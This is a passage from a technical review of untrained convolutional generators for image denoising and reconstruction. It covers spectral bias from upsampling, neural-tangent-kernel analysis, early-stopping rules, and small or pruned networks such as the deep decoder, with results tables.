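Width weakens this second source of bias. As Chakrabarty and Maji added channels, the convolutional network fitted both waves faster, with a larger gain for the fast wave. With 1,280 channels per layer, it usually fitted the fast wave first. This agrees with the four-generator experiment, where the gap vanished at high over-parameterisation. One likely reason is the starting weights. A 3 × 3 filter whose nine weights are drawn independently around zero passes every frequency with the same power on average, so a wide layer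 of such filters has little tendency to smooth. Interpolation weights, by contrast, are all positive, and neither network width nor fitting changes them.

Adding 3 × 3 filters to a network that already upsamples can help or hurt, depending on how the networks are compared. Heckel and Hand kept the number of weights nearly constant by giving the 3 × 3 version 22 channels and the 1 × 1 version 64. The 1 × 1 version reproduced clean photographs about 1 dB more accurately. Kim and Lee compared the deep decoder with a 3 × 3 variant that has about nine times as many weights. On nine noisy colour images, the larger network was ahead at the best step of each run, by 30.03 to 28.73 dB. By step 3,000 it had fallen behind, at 26.80 dB to 27.67 dB, because it fitted the noise sooner.

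### Depth, width and skip connections

In the usual hourglass network, each additional level adds an upsampling layer, so a deeper network smooths more. Making the network wider adds channels that can generate high frequencies, with no extra smoothing. Liu and colleagues found that deeper networks blurred finely textured images, while wider networks fitted more noise on coarsely textured ones. Width mattered most in shallow networks and hardly at all in sufficiently deep ones, where the repeated smoothing outweighs the effect of the extra channels.

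The usual way of changing depth therefore changes two things at once. When Liu and colleagues kept all the convolutional layers of a five-layer decoder but took out some of its upsampling, and also chose the width to suit each image, PSNR at noise level 25 rose by 0.2 dB on nine colour images and by 3.1 dB on a set of 68. So at least some of the blur in deep networks comes from the number of upsampling steps and not from the number of layers. (At noise level 50, the same changes made almost no difference on either set.)

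Skip connections have the opposite effect to depth. Values that take these shortcuts pass through fewer smoothing filters on their way to the output. From an experiment with 7,424 architectures, Liu and colleagues conclude that skip connections make a deep network behave like a shallower one. The connections reduce over-smoothing in deep networks and have less effect in networks with three levels or fewer. Liu and colleagues interpret the restoration scores as a sign that skip connections likely work by lowering the "effective upsampling rate".

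It would explain why Ulyanov and colleagues found skip connections harmful for filling a large hole, which requires extending patterns over a long distance, but useful for denoising, which requires keeping fine detail. *Optimal Eye Surgeon* (2024), which describes a method for removing weights from a randomly initialised generator before fitting it, may offer some indirect support. In a six-level hourglass, the method removed the largest share from the middle layers, which hold the coarsest version of the image. If those weights are the most dispensable, an hourglass with fewer levels may lose little.

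### Fine texture and the choice of network for each image

A preference for low frequencies helps only if the picture is smoother than the damage. Chakrabarty and Maji tested the reverse case by adding slowly varying noise to two finely detailed pictures, "Barbara" and "Baboon". After 20 steps the network had reproduced the noise but not the detail, and after 500 it had reproduced both. The output did not resemble the clean picture at any step, so no stopping rule could have recovered it.

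The problem is milder with ordinary noise. Fur, fabric and foliage share their high frequencies with the noise, so a filter strong enough to suppress the noise also suppresses the texture. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend shallow, wide networks for finely textured images and narrower ones for coarse images. Their system always uses a two-level hourglass and varies only the width, which is set to 32, 64 or 128 channels by a classifier that measures the texture of the damaged image. The classifier must be trained on labelled examples, so the complete method needs outside data, although the generator does not.

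Matching the network to the image's texture improves quality modestly over using one standard network at moderate noise. After 3,000 steps at noise level 25, the texture-matched networks were 0.2 dB ahead of the default deep image prior on nine colour images and 1.2 dB ahead on twelve grey ones, but 0.4 dB behind on the set of 68 images. At noise level 50 they were ahead on all three sets, by 0.4 to 2.4 dB. When Kim and Lee reran both methods, the difference at the best step was at most 0.3 dB in either direction. Matching more dependably reduces the network's size, to between 50,000 and 920,000 weights from the default's 2.3 million.

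Images that look less like holiday photographs have more to gain. Meyer, Wissel and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Parameter Selection in Deep Image Prior for Fluorescence Microscopy Image Denoising*, searched over depth, width, skip connections and stopping time for 110 microscope images, then tested ways of transferring the best settings to 55 others. The average scores on those 55 were:

| Settings | PSNR (dB) |
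|---|---|
| Original deep image prior | 31.90 |
| One setting for all images | 33.72 |
| One setting per type of microscope and specimen | 34.99 |
| Best setting for each image | 35.56 |

Half of the possible improvement came from a single setting better suited to microscopy, and most of the rest came from knowing the type of image. The search also confirmed the link to texture, since images with strong local contrasts did best with shallower, wider networks and smoother images did best with deeper, narrower ones, although the trend was weak beyond five levels or 128 channels. Networks with skip connections did better in almost all configurations. But the best stopping time also varied, from a few hundred steps for some widefield images to 2,900 for images from other microscopes, so the table does not measure the effect of architecture alone.

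### Adding the bias to other networks

If fixed smoothing filters carry most of the bias, adding them to a different kind of network should give that network a similar bias. Liu and colleagues tested this on Swin-UNet, a transformer, which combines values from different positions using weights that depend on the values themselves. Swin-UNet enlarges its grid with trainable layers. When they replaced these layers with bilinear upsampling, the results agreed with what they had seen in convolutional networks. The published evidence is a visual comparison, so the case for transformers is much weaker than the case for convolutional generators.

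Coordinate networks, by contrast, can be too smooth. On one test image, Chakrabarty and Maji saw the deep image prior start to fit noise at 500 steps, while their coordinate network had produced only a blurred version of the noise after 50,000. A common remedy is to replace the raw coordinates with sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency, known as Fourier features. The highest frequency then controls how easily the network produces fine detail.

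Liu, Pang and colleagues (2023), several of whom had earlier studied upsampling, applied this idea to ordinary convolutional generators in *Architecture-Agnostic Untrained Network Priors for Image Reconstruction with Frequency Regularization*. They note that a random code contains all frequencies equally, so high frequencies are readily available from the first layer on. They either blurred the code or replaced it with low-frequency Fourier features, and tested six encoder-decoders on brain MRI scans with about three quarters of the measurements missing. At the end of the run, the six networks scored between 29.08 and 31.68 dB with the usual random code, and between 32.03 and 33.34 dB with a blurred one. The shallow, wide network that had scored worst with the random code scored best with the blurred one.

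Changing only the input code halved the gap between architectures, from 2.6 to 1.3 dB. Comparisons that always use a random code may therefore overstate how much the choice of architecture matters. On knee scans, a small two-level network scored 27.62 dB at the end of its run and 29.59 dB with an automatic stopping rule. With slow Fourier features as its code, it reached 32.07 dB without stopping early, so the code did more than delay overfitting. Deeper networks gained less from a smoother code and more from stronger filters in their upsampling layers, as expected if later layers can regenerate the high frequencies that the code lacks.

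The preference can also be moved out of the network and into the data term. In *Deep Spectral Prior*, Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare the frequencies of the output and the measurement instead of their pixels. They report better restorations than the classical deep image prior, with no need for early stopping. Because their frequency preference is partly explicit, this result is weaker evidence of what an architecture contributes.

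Fixed filters that extract edges and fine detail can help, as smoothing filters do. Kim and Lee built a generator from 1 × 1 filters, upsampling and a fixed pooling step, with no trainable spatial filters. The pooling step averages each value with its neighbours over 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 windows and subtracts the average from the original, which leaves mainly edges and fine detail. Without this step, the generator scored 28.25 dB on nine noisy images, and its outputs contained too little high-frequency content. The score rose to 28.82 dB with the step in the encoder alone, 30.46 dB with it in the decoder alone, and 30.55 dB with it in both.

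That is slightly better than the 30.21 dB they measured for the deep image prior, with a tenth of the weights, so good denoising does not require trainable 3 × 3 filters, at least on this set. The large gain in the decoder also fits the frequency account, because upsampling blurs the image there and a sharpening filter can restore some of the lost detail. In a test on one photograph, the high-frequency part of the error stayed fairly stable during fitting, whereas it kept growing with the deep image prior. A fixed sharpening filter can apparently recover detail while giving the network less freedom to fit noise than trainable filters do.

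## Why gradient descent fits structure before noise

Fixed smoothing filters make a generator's weights affect smooth patterns in its output more strongly than rough ones. Gradient descent corrects each pattern at a speed that depends on how strongly the weights affect it, so it fits smooth patterns faster. Calculating these speeds takes a few lines if the generator's output is linear in its weights, and the result holds approximately for very wide networks.

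### A linear generator

Let the output be x = Jc, where c lists the weights and J is a fixed matrix, and let y be the noisy image. Gradient descent on ½‖y − Jc‖² starts at c = 0 and repeats

c(τ+1) = c(τ) + ηJᵀ(y − Jc(τ)),

where τ counts the steps and η is the step size. The residual r(τ) = y − Jc(τ) is the part of the noisy image that the output still lacks. Multiplying the update by J and subtracting it from y gives

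r(τ+1) = (I − ηJJᵀ) r(τ),

so every step multiplies the residual by the same matrix. The singular value decomposition of J splits the output into perpendicular patterns w_1, …, w_n. Each pattern has a singular value σ_i, which measures how far the output can move along w_i when the weights move by a distance of 1. Multiplying w_i by JJᵀ only rescales it by σ_i², so the patterns never mix:

r(τ) = Σ_i (1 − ησ_i²)^τ ⟨w_i, y⟩ w_i.

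Here ⟨w_i, y⟩ is the amount of pattern i in the noisy image. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi build their theory of untrained generators on this formula. It shows that gradient descent converges to a perfect fit if the step size is at most 1/σ_1² and no singular value is zero. It also shows that the two-pixel toy generator from the background section corrects common brightness nine times as fast as contrast because σ² is 18 for brightness and 2 for contrast.

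Suppose the picture lies entirely along a pattern with σ² = 1 and the noise along one with σ² = 0.01. With a step size of η = 0.5, each step fits half of the remaining picture but only half a per cent of the remaining noise.

| Steps | Picture still missing | Noise already in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 4.9% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 99.3% |

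Stopping gradient descent after 10 steps recovers nearly the whole picture with a twentieth of the noise. Continuing to 1,000 steps reproduces the noisy image. Real noise spreads over all patterns, including those that make up the picture, and no choice of stopping time can separate that share of the noise from the picture.

### The same fit with the identity matrix

To see where the selectivity comes from, replace J with the identity matrix, so that each weight is simply one pixel. Every singular value is now 1, and the output after τ steps is

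x(τ) = (1 − (1 − η)^τ) y.

After 10 steps with η = 0.5, the output contains 99.9% of the picture and 99.9% of the noise. A smaller step size slows both equally. *Regularization by architecture* (2018) describes this case as a trivial network that outputs its own weights and notes that gradient descent on it is the Landweber iteration, a classical method for inverse problems.

Stopping early still helps a little, because a slightly darker copy of the image also contains slightly less noise. If the average squared pixel value is 20,000 and the noise variance is 625, the best amount of darkening lowers the squared error from 625 to 606, a gain of 0.13 dB. At the same noise level, the plain output of the deep image prior gained about 9 dB in tests by Ulyanov and colleagues.

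Both calculations use the same optimiser, step size and number of steps. Only J differs, so the selectivity comes from J, which the architecture supplies. Gradient descent is still necessary, because a solver that went directly to the perfect fit would return the noisy image with either matrix. But gradient descent fits components at different speeds only when their singular values differ, and the identity matrix's singular values are all equal.

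This clean separation holds for denoising, where the measurement operator A does nothing. For other problems, Arridge and colleagues give the update of the image as

x(τ+1) = x(τ) − ηJJᵀAᵀ(Ax(τ) − y),

so the speeds depend on A as well. A tomography scanner measures some patterns much more strongly than others, and an early-stopped Landweber iteration can exploit that without any network. In that setting some of the selectivity comes from the physics of the measurement.

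In inpainting, by contrast, A deletes pixels, and if JJᵀ is the identity matrix, the missing pixels keep their starting values. The off-diagonal entries of JJᵀ carry corrections from known pixels to missing ones. For the toy generator, JJᵀ has 10 on its diagonal and 8 elsewhere, so a correction that changes the visible pixel by 10 changes the missing one by 8. This is why gradient descent filled the missing pixel with 8 when the visible one measured 10.

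### From a matrix to a network

A real generator is not linear in its weights, but close to the starting weights θ0 a straight-line approximation holds:

f_θ(z) ≈ f_θ0(z) + J(θ − θ0).

J is now the Jacobian, the matrix that lists how much each output value changes when each weight changes slightly. If the weights stay close enough to θ0 that J is nearly constant, the formula for the residual still applies, with y − f_θ0(z) in place of y.

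The product K = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Its eigenvectors are the patterns w_i and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values σ_i². The entry for pixels p and q is

K(p, q) = Σ_k (∂f_p/∂θ_k)(∂f_q/∂θ_k),

which is large when the same weights push both pixels in the same direction. (In most uses the kernel also compares a network's responses to different inputs. A generator with a fixed code has only one input, so only the comparison between output values remains.)

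Width keeps the Jacobian nearly constant, because when a network has very many weights, each one has to change only a little to produce a given change in the output. As *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) recounts, Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of a feed-forward network under gradient descent converges to a fixed kernel as its layers become infinitely wide, for any bounded training time. The smallest eigenvalue of this kernel then determines how quickly the network completes its fit. A small eigenvalue delays the fit, which is a drawback when the goal is to fit all the data but useful in denoising, where the patterns that the network fits slowly contain mostly noise.

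The Jacobian depends on the starting weights and the code z as well as the network's layout. Arridge and colleagues computed the four leading eigenvectors of K for their X-ray scan of a walnut, once with random noise as the code and once with a rough conventional reconstruction. The eigenvectors looked more like the walnut with the rough reconstruction. In that case, the network is biased towards this particular object from the start, so the bias does not come from the architecture alone.

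### A theorem for two layers

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi turn this picture into a theorem for the generator

G(C) = ReLU(UC)v.

C is an array of trainable weights with n rows, one for each output value, and k columns, one for each channel. U slides a fixed filter u along every channel, and v adds up the channels with fixed weights, half of them +1/√k and half −1/√k. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

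- The clean signal x is a combination of the p slowest trigonometric functions, which are a constant and then sines and cosines of increasing frequency.
- The noise is Gaussian with variance ς²/n for each value, so its total energy averages ς².
- The fit uses plain gradient descent with a small constant step size, starting from random Gaussian weights.
- The network has at least C_u n/ε⁸ channels, where C_u depends on the filter and ε is the error one is willing to accept from the straight-line approximation.

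For this network, the singular vectors of the Jacobian are approximately the trigonometric functions, whatever the filter. The filter affects only the singular values, which Heckel and Soltanolkotabi call the dual kernel:

σ = ‖u‖ √|F g(u ⊛ u / ‖u‖²)|, with g(t) = ½(1 − arccos(t)/π) t.

To compute it, one first convolves the filter with itself (⊛). For a symmetric filter, such as an interpolation filter, this measures how much two copies of the filter overlap at each distance. The overlap ranges from 1 at the same position down to 0 at positions too far apart to share any weights. The function g accounts for ReLU. A weight can move two pixels together only if ReLU lets its channel through at both, which happens with probability ½(1 − arccos(t)/π). Finally, the discrete Fourier transform F converts these overlaps into one value for each frequency.

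Applying the formula to three filters shows how much the fixed filter matters. The last column compares σ² for a constant signal with σ² for one that alternates at every pixel.

| Fixed filter | Constant relative to alternation |
|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 1 |
| ½, 1, ½ | 10 |
| ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½, ¼ | 56 |

Without smoothing, the dual kernel is flat, so the network fits every pattern at the same speed, as the identity matrix does. Neither ReLU nor the enormous number of weights makes it fit an image faster than noise.

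In the middle row, the network eventually fits the fastest alternation, at about a tenth of the speed. This is consistent with the frequency analysis of upsampling, in which linear interpolation has no response to that alternation. A purely linear network with this filter could never produce the pattern, but ReLU reintroduces some of it.

The theorem bounds the error after τ steps, with high probability:

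‖G(C_τ) − x‖ ≤ (1 − ησ_p²)^τ ‖x‖ + ς√(2p/n) + ε‖y‖.

The three terms are the signal not yet fitted, the noise already fitted, and the error from the linear approximation. The stopping time τ is when the network has fitted a fraction √(p/n) of pattern p + 1, the pattern outside the signal that it fits fastest. This choice explains the size of the second term, the noise. Each pattern contains noise energy of ς²/n on average. By time τ, the network can have fitted all the noise in the p signal patterns, which totals pς²/n. It has fitted at most a fraction p/n of the noise energy in the other patterns, which adds at most another pς²/n.

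The squared error from noise is therefore proportional to pς²/n, and no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. If the signal needs one in twenty of the patterns, at most a tenth of the noise energy remains, a reduction of at least 10 dB.

The first term is also small only if the singular values drop steeply after pattern p. In the one-in-twenty example, the network has fitted 99% of the slowest signal pattern by the stopping time only if σ_p² is about 18 times σ_{p+1}². Heckel and Soltanolkotabi note that wide triangular and Gaussian filters produce a sharp drop after the leading patterns. The bound is pessimistic for most pictures, because it is calculated as if the whole signal were made of the slowest pattern.

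### How far the theorem reaches

The generators that people use to restore images have many layers, and most of these generators have trainable filters. The bias of these filters fades in very wide networks. People almost always fit the generators with Adam, and Arridge and colleagues note that the straight-line approximation fails for Adam. The signal model is also simplified. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi justify it on the grounds that photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, but a sharp edge contains waves of every frequency.

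The required width is far larger than the widths used in practice. Keeping the last term below a tenth of ‖y‖ takes a hundred million channels per output value, multiplied by the constant C_u, whereas the default deep image prior has 128 channels per layer.

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi therefore checked a more realistic case numerically. They fitted a four-layer deep decoder with 64 channels to a one-dimensional signal of 512 values and computed the network's Jacobian at the start, after 50 steps and after 3,500 steps. The Jacobian's five leading patterns stayed close to slow sines and cosines throughout. Patterns with smaller singular values were far from pure waves, but they contained higher frequencies, so the order from smooth to rough remained even though the theorem's exact description no longer held.

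A larger problem is that the theory may explain the wrong kind of denoising. In the straight-line regime, the early-stopped output is essentially a blurred copy of the noisy image, with each wave reduced by a fixed factor and the fast waves reduced most. Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems*, acknowledge that untrained networks typically do not operate in this regime, and that the analysis cannot capture what makes them work so much better than linear models. The theorem accounts for the order of fitting, but not for why the results can be so much better than a blur. The same survey shows this order in an experiment where an over-parameterised deep decoder fits a photograph in about 300 steps and pure noise in about 3,000.

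### Why the best stopping time varies

Early stopping is the choice of τ. More steps bring in more of the picture and more of the noise, and the best τ balances the two. For a single pattern, let s² be the energy of the picture, ν² the energy of the noise, and q = (1 − ησ²)^τ the fraction still missing. The expected error is

q²s² + (1 − q)²ν²,

which is smallest when q = ν²/(s² + ν²). Solving for the number of steps gives

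τ = ln(1 + s²/ν²) / (−ln(1 − ησ²)).

For the slow pattern in the worked example (σ² = 0.01, η = 0.5), the best time to stop depends on the ratio of the picture's energy to the noise's energy in that pattern. It is after 2 steps when the ratio is 0.01, 138 steps when it is 1, and 921 steps when it is 100.

Two photographs fitted by the same network can have the same Jacobian but contain different amounts of each pattern. Fine detail makes the best stopping time later, and stronger noise makes it earlier. Since fitting stops at the same step for all patterns, even the best stopping time τ is a compromise between them.

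Experiments agree with the direction of these effects. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior*, ran an automatic stopping rule on 68 photographs, using a modified version of the deep image prior. It stopped after 3,962 steps on average at noise level 15, after 3,068 at level 25 and after 1,548 at level 50. The standard deviation was about 2,000 steps or more at each level, so a fixed number of steps would have suited few of the photographs. (These are the rule's choices, which need not be the true best steps.)

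### Stopping without the clean image

The misfit to the noisy image gives no obvious signal of when to stop. In the linear model it falls steadily, even after the best step, and Wang and colleagues found no correlation between the trends of the misfit and PSNR in real fits. They also tried three automatic measures of image quality that need no clean reference. On some images, selecting outputs with these measures gave a PSNR more than 10 dB below the peak.

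Their own rule watches how much the output fluctuates. It takes W successive outputs, 100 by default, and computes their variance around their mean:

VAR(t) = (1/W) Σ_w ‖x(t+w) − mean‖², with w running from 0 to W − 1.

Early in the run the output changes quickly, so the variance is high. Near the best step, the variance should be low because the outputs scatter around the clean picture. It rises again when noise starts to pull the outputs away from that picture. The rule stores the output with the lowest variance so far and ends the run after 1,000 steps without a new minimum.

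There is little theory behind this stopping rule. Wang and colleagues prove that the variance in the linear model falls at every step when the step size is small, so it has no minimum and the rule would never stop the fit. They also derive an upper bound that falls and then rises, but the variance need not do the same. The rise in variance in real fits must come from something the linear model leaves out.

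The rule still works well on many images. On 1,024 photographs with real camera noise, it stopped on average 0.92 dB below the peak, and it lost less than 2 dB on over 95% of them. On 30 MRI reconstructions, it lost 0.23 dB. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles with finely textured images, and Arridge and colleagues warn that it can be severely suboptimal for computed tomography.

Huang and colleagues estimate the error itself instead of looking for a side effect of overfitting. Suppose one had a second photograph of the same scene, y2 = x + n2, whose noise n2 is independent of the first and has variance s² per pixel. For any output x(t) fitted to the first photograph, the average distance to the second is

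average of ‖x(t) − y2‖²/N = ‖x(t) − x‖²/N + s²,

where N is the number of pixels. The cross term vanishes because the new noise has nothing to do with the output. The constant s² does not change where the minimum lies, so a noisy reference is nearly as good as the clean image for choosing a step. The remaining random error shrinks roughly as 1/√N, and even a small photograph has tens of thousands of pixels.

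A second photograph is rarely available, so Huang and colleagues propose three substitutes. One is the channel rule described earlier, which picks the two colour channels that look most alike. For greyscale images, the held-out rule leaves about 2% of the pixels out of the fit and measures the error on them. The added-noise rule makes two noisier copies of the image. Extra output channels learn to reproduce one copy, and the rule compares their output with the other copy. It stops the fit when the difference has its highest average frequency.

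The table gives the average loss in decibels relative to the best step of the same run, so lower is better.

| Images and damage | Running variance | Self-referenced rule |
|---|---|---|
| CT scans, Gaussian noise | 0.94 | 0.35 (held-out) |
| CT scans, Poisson noise | 3.15 | 2.03 (held-out) |
| CT scans, Poisson noise | 4.46 | 0.80 (added-noise) |
| Proton-density MRI scans, Poisson noise | 2.93 | 4.49 (held-out) |
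| Urban photographs, 4× super-resolution, Gaussian noise | 1.20 | 0.07 (channel) |
| Urban photographs, half the pixels missing, Gaussian noise | 3.63 | 1.16 (channel) |
| Urban photographs, 70% missing, Gaussian noise | 3.21 | 2.22 (channel) |

The self-referenced rules perform better in most cases, often by a wide margin. Poisson noise, which is stronger in brighter areas, makes the held-out rule less reliable because s² is no longer the same for every pixel. If the held-out pixels are not typical of the image, their error is misleading. Inpainting is also still hard for the channel rule. The comparison is less certain because Huang and colleagues computed the running variance over 1,000 steps, ten times the default window. This may not matter much, since Wang and colleagues had found their rule fairly insensitive to this setting.

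An older alternative, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, calculates the expected error from the noisy image and the noise level. Even when Huang and colleagues supplied the true noise level, it lost 1.16 dB on a selection of colour photographs with Gaussian noise, compared with 0.17 dB for the channel rule. The estimate is correct on average over many noisy versions of an image, but a user has only one. Meyer and colleagues reuse the stopping time and other settings from similar microscope images, so they don't need to detect when to stop.

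A substitute reference works only to the extent that its noise is independent. In a simplified model, Huang and colleagues find that the rule stops when the output contains a fraction

α = S/(S + V)

of the noise, where S is the energy of the noise that both images share and V is the energy of the noise that they do not share. If S is a ninth of V, the rule lets in a tenth of the noise by amplitude, or 1% of its energy. If the noise is identical in every channel, α is 1 and the channel rule accepts all of it. This case does occur in the literature: Heckel and Soltanolkotabi added the same noise to all three channels in a denoising test on 100 photographs.

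### Scores at the best step

Wang and colleagues observe that most earlier work on the deep image prior reported the highest PSNR of the run, a score that requires stopping at the best step. On their 1,024 photographs, that peak was 0.92 dB above what their stopping rule achieved. This gap is often larger than the difference between the generators being compared. For example, Kim and Lee's convolution-free network beat the deep image prior by 0.34 dB at the best step.

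Using the clean image to choose when to stop training helps some networks more than others. A network that fits noise quickly may reach a high peak in image quality but stay there only briefly, so a stopping rule that doesn't use the clean image can easily miss it. A slower network stays near its peak for longer. Using the clean image can therefore reverse the ranking of two networks, as it did for Kim and Lee's two versions of the deep decoder.

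Reporting only the distance from the peak has the opposite weakness, because a method can shrink that distance by lowering the peak. Huang and colleagues therefore report both numbers. On colour photographs with Gaussian noise, the added-noise rule changed the fit and lowered its average peak from 21.91 to 21.78 dB. The output it selected scored 21.61 dB, compared with 20.84 dB for the output that the running variance selected from the unmodified fit.

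## What remains without early stopping

An over-parameterised generator eventually reproduces the noisy image, so it removes noise only if the fit stops in time. One way to avoid this is to use a generator that cannot reproduce most of the noise, whatever its weights. That also makes the result less dependent on the optimiser. In other problems, many images match the measurements exactly. Gradient descent can run to convergence and still find a good one, but a different optimiser may find a worse one.

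### The deep decoder

Heckel and Hand designed the deep decoder to work without early stopping. It starts from a fixed random block B_0, with 16 × 16 positions and k channels, and each layer computes

B_{i+1} = cn(relu(U_i B_i C_i)).

The trainable matrix C_i mixes the k channels at each position. U_i doubles the height and width by bilinear interpolation, and cn rescales each channel to a trainable mean and spread. The last of the six layers does not enlarge the grid. The output is x = sigmoid(B_6 C_6), where C_6 combines the channels into three colours and the sigmoid keeps every value between 0 and 1.

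With k = 64, the six mixing matrices have 4,096 weights each, or 24,576 in total. The rescaling adds 768 and the colour output adds 192, so the network has 25,536 weights to represent the 786,432 values of a 512 × 512 colour image.

A small network is useful only if it can still produce photographs. Heckel and Hand fitted deep decoders to 100 random photographs from the large image collection ImageNet and compared the results with wavelet compression, a standard method that represents an image as a sum of short, localised waves and keeps only the largest coefficients. The deep decoder was slightly more accurate for most photographs when each method used about 25,000 numbers per image, but wavelets were slightly more accurate at about 100,000 numbers (k = 128). The comparison somewhat favours wavelets, because it doesn't count the information needed to record which coefficients were kept.

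Heckel and Hand then denoised ten images with k = 128. The noisy images averaged 20.7 dB. After denoising, the average was 25.1 dB with the deep image prior, 25.7 dB with BM3D and 27.0 dB with the deep decoder. The deep decoder beat the deep image prior on eight of the ten, but lost by 2.3 dB on a zebra and by 1.4 dB on "Baboon", both of which have fine, high-contrast texture.

The scores of the other two methods look low in this test. At about the same noise level, Ulyanov and colleagues measured gains of 9 dB for the deep image prior and 11 dB for CBM3D, roughly twice as large. Shi and colleagues later compared the methods on 68 photographs and ranked the deep decoder last. It scored 1.9 dB less than the deep image prior at noise level 15, 1.2 dB less at 25 and 0.5 dB less at 50. The shrinking gap makes sense, because the detail a small network loses matters less when there is more noise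 to remove. Shi and colleagues scored the deep image prior at its best step, which favours it.

### How much noise the network can fit

Heckel and Hand prove a limit for a version with a single layer and one output channel, G(C) = relu(U_0 B_0 C_0)c_1, where C_0 is a k × k matrix and c_1 has k entries. Let η be Gaussian noise with n independent values of equal variance, and let n_0 be the number of positions in B_0. If k² log(n_0)/n is at most 1/32, then with probability at least 1 − 2n_0^(−k²),

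min_C ‖G(C) − η‖² ≥ ‖η‖² (1 − 20 k² log(n_0)/n).

The left side is the smallest misfit that any choice of weights can achieve. The formula contains no step size, number of steps or optimiser, so it describes the set of outputs the network can produce.

The proof first fixes which positions ReLU sets to zero in each channel. The output is then a weighted sum of at most k² fixed patterns, so it lies in a subspace of at most k² dimensions within the n-dimensional space of images. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so on average at most k²/n of its energy lies in any one such subspace. Changing which positions ReLU sets to zero can change the subspace, and the logarithm accounts for the many subspaces available to the network.

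The guarantee is loose. Suppose one layer enlarges a 16 × 16 grid directly to a 512 × 512 grey image. With k = 32, a single slice contains about 0.4% of the noise energy, but the proposition only guarantees that the network can fit at most 43%. With k = 64, the condition fails and the proposition gives no bound. The guarantee may be weaker still, because the proof bounds the number of slices by n^(k²) in one place and by n_0^(k²) in another. If the formula used log(n) instead of log(n_0), even k = 32 would fail the condition. Based on simulations and preliminary analysis, Heckel and Hand expect a similar bound for deeper networks.

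Their experiments are more convincing than the constants. They fitted the deep decoder and the deep image prior to a photograph of an astronaut and, separately, to pure noise. Both networks reproduced the photograph after enough steps, but only the deep image prior reproduced the noise. On the noisy photograph, the deep decoder gave its best result after about 5,000 steps and an only mildly worse one after 50,000.

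A rough calculation agrees with this. If a network with N weights absorbs a fraction N/n of the noise energy, the deep decoder with k = 128 absorbs about 13%, which would raise the noisy astronaut image from 20.6 to 29.5 dB, close to the measured 29.8 dB. For "Baboon", the calculation gives 29.2 dB but the measured score was 21.4 dB, so about five sixths of the remaining error would be lost detail rather than noise.

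Users of the deep decoder don't have to choose a stopping time, but they still have to choose a width, and the right width depends on the noise. Heckel and Hand found that k = 64 or 128 worked best when the noisy image scored about 20 dB, and k = 32 when it scored about 14 dB. The growing networks of Zhu and colleagues automate a similar choice, but only if the noise level is known. Zhu and colleagues prove guarantees for the best-fitting network of each size, but they do not prove that an optimiser will find it.

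### Few weights are not enough

Liu and colleagues object that having few weights does not guarantee good denoising or remove the need for early stopping. The first claim follows from the proposition, which holds for any upsampling matrix U_0, including one that scatters neighbouring pixels across the image. A network with such a matrix would fit very little of a photograph as well as very little noise.

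Liu and colleagues cite ConvDecoder, a variant of the deep decoder with 3 × 3 filters. They found that it overfitted less than the deep decoder, even though it has about 890,000 weights compared with 100,000. This is weak evidence about small networks, because 890,000 is more than the number of values in a 512 × 512 colour image. The result also conflicts with Kim and Lee's rerun, in which a 3 × 3 variant fitted noise sooner than the original.

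The objection still applies to the deep decoder, which lost about a decibel between its best step and step 3,000 in Kim and Lee's test. Its protection against overfitting depends on the image size. With k = 128, it has one weight for every eight values of a 512 × 512 colour image, but more weights than a 256 × 256 grey image has pixels.

### Choosing which weights to keep

Better evidence for the objection comes from networks of equal size that differ in which weights they contain. *Optimal Eye Surgeon* starts with an encoder-decoder of about three million random weights θ_0 and looks for a mask m, a list of zeros and ones, that minimises

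‖G(θ_0 ⊙ m, z) − y‖²,

where y is the noisy image. The weights keep their random values during this search, and the mask only decides which of them to delete. Nobody could try every mask, so the method gives each weight a probability of staying and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps most of them low. It then keeps the most probable few per cent of the weights. With these random weights alone, the network already produces a blurred version of the picture. The method then fits the remaining weights to the noisy image for 40,000 steps of Adam, without early stopping.

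The experiments on 14 photographs at noise level 25 compared this mask with other ways of keeping 5% of the weights.

| Weights kept | Average PSNR after the full run (dB) |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.6 |
| SynFlow, which preserves the flow of signals through the layers | 22.5 |
| Largest weights after repeated full fits to the noisy image | 24.8 |
| Mask learned at the random start | 26.0 |

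Random deletion tends to remove whole layers, so the output is a uniform image. The SynFlow result is more informative. The complete network averaged 22.0 dB after the full run on 13 of these photographs, so deleting 95% of the weights by this rule gave almost no protection. Keeping the largest weights after a full fit did better, but those weights had become large partly by fitting noise. (The tables list identical scores for the learned mask at 3% and at 5%, so its exact size is uncertain.)

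On the same 13 photographs, the deep decoder averaged 25.7 dB and the sparse 3% network 26.1 dB, although the deep decoder had slightly more weights. A test on a noisy chessboard with very fine squares suggests why. The complete network reproduced the noise along with the edges, the deep decoder removed both, and the sparse network removed only the noise. When the sparse network was fitted to pure noise, its output also contained more of the frequencies that make up horizontal and vertical edges.

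Even a well-chosen small network can make an image worse if the noise is weak. At noise level 12, a noisy image scores about 26.5 dB. On "Baboon", the sparse network's output scored 25.9 dB and the deep decoder's scored 24.1 dB, both below the noisy image. The complete network scored 27.3 dB after overfitting for 40,000 steps.

Masks learned from one noisy photograph worked only slightly less well on others, including when they were transferred between faces and buildings. A mask therefore seems to capture something that photographs have in common rather than just storing one picture, although the best mask for a picture was usually the one learned from it.

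### Limiting the sensitivity of each layer

Shi and colleagues kept a large generator and limited its weights instead of deleting them. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, so L measures how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. For a convolutional layer, L is at most the spectral norm of its weights, which is the largest factor by which they can stretch an input. Shi and colleagues argue that the layer's response at frequency q is at most this norm divided by q², so producing fine detail requires large weights. They therefore replace the weights w of each layer by

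w / max(1, ‖w‖/λ),

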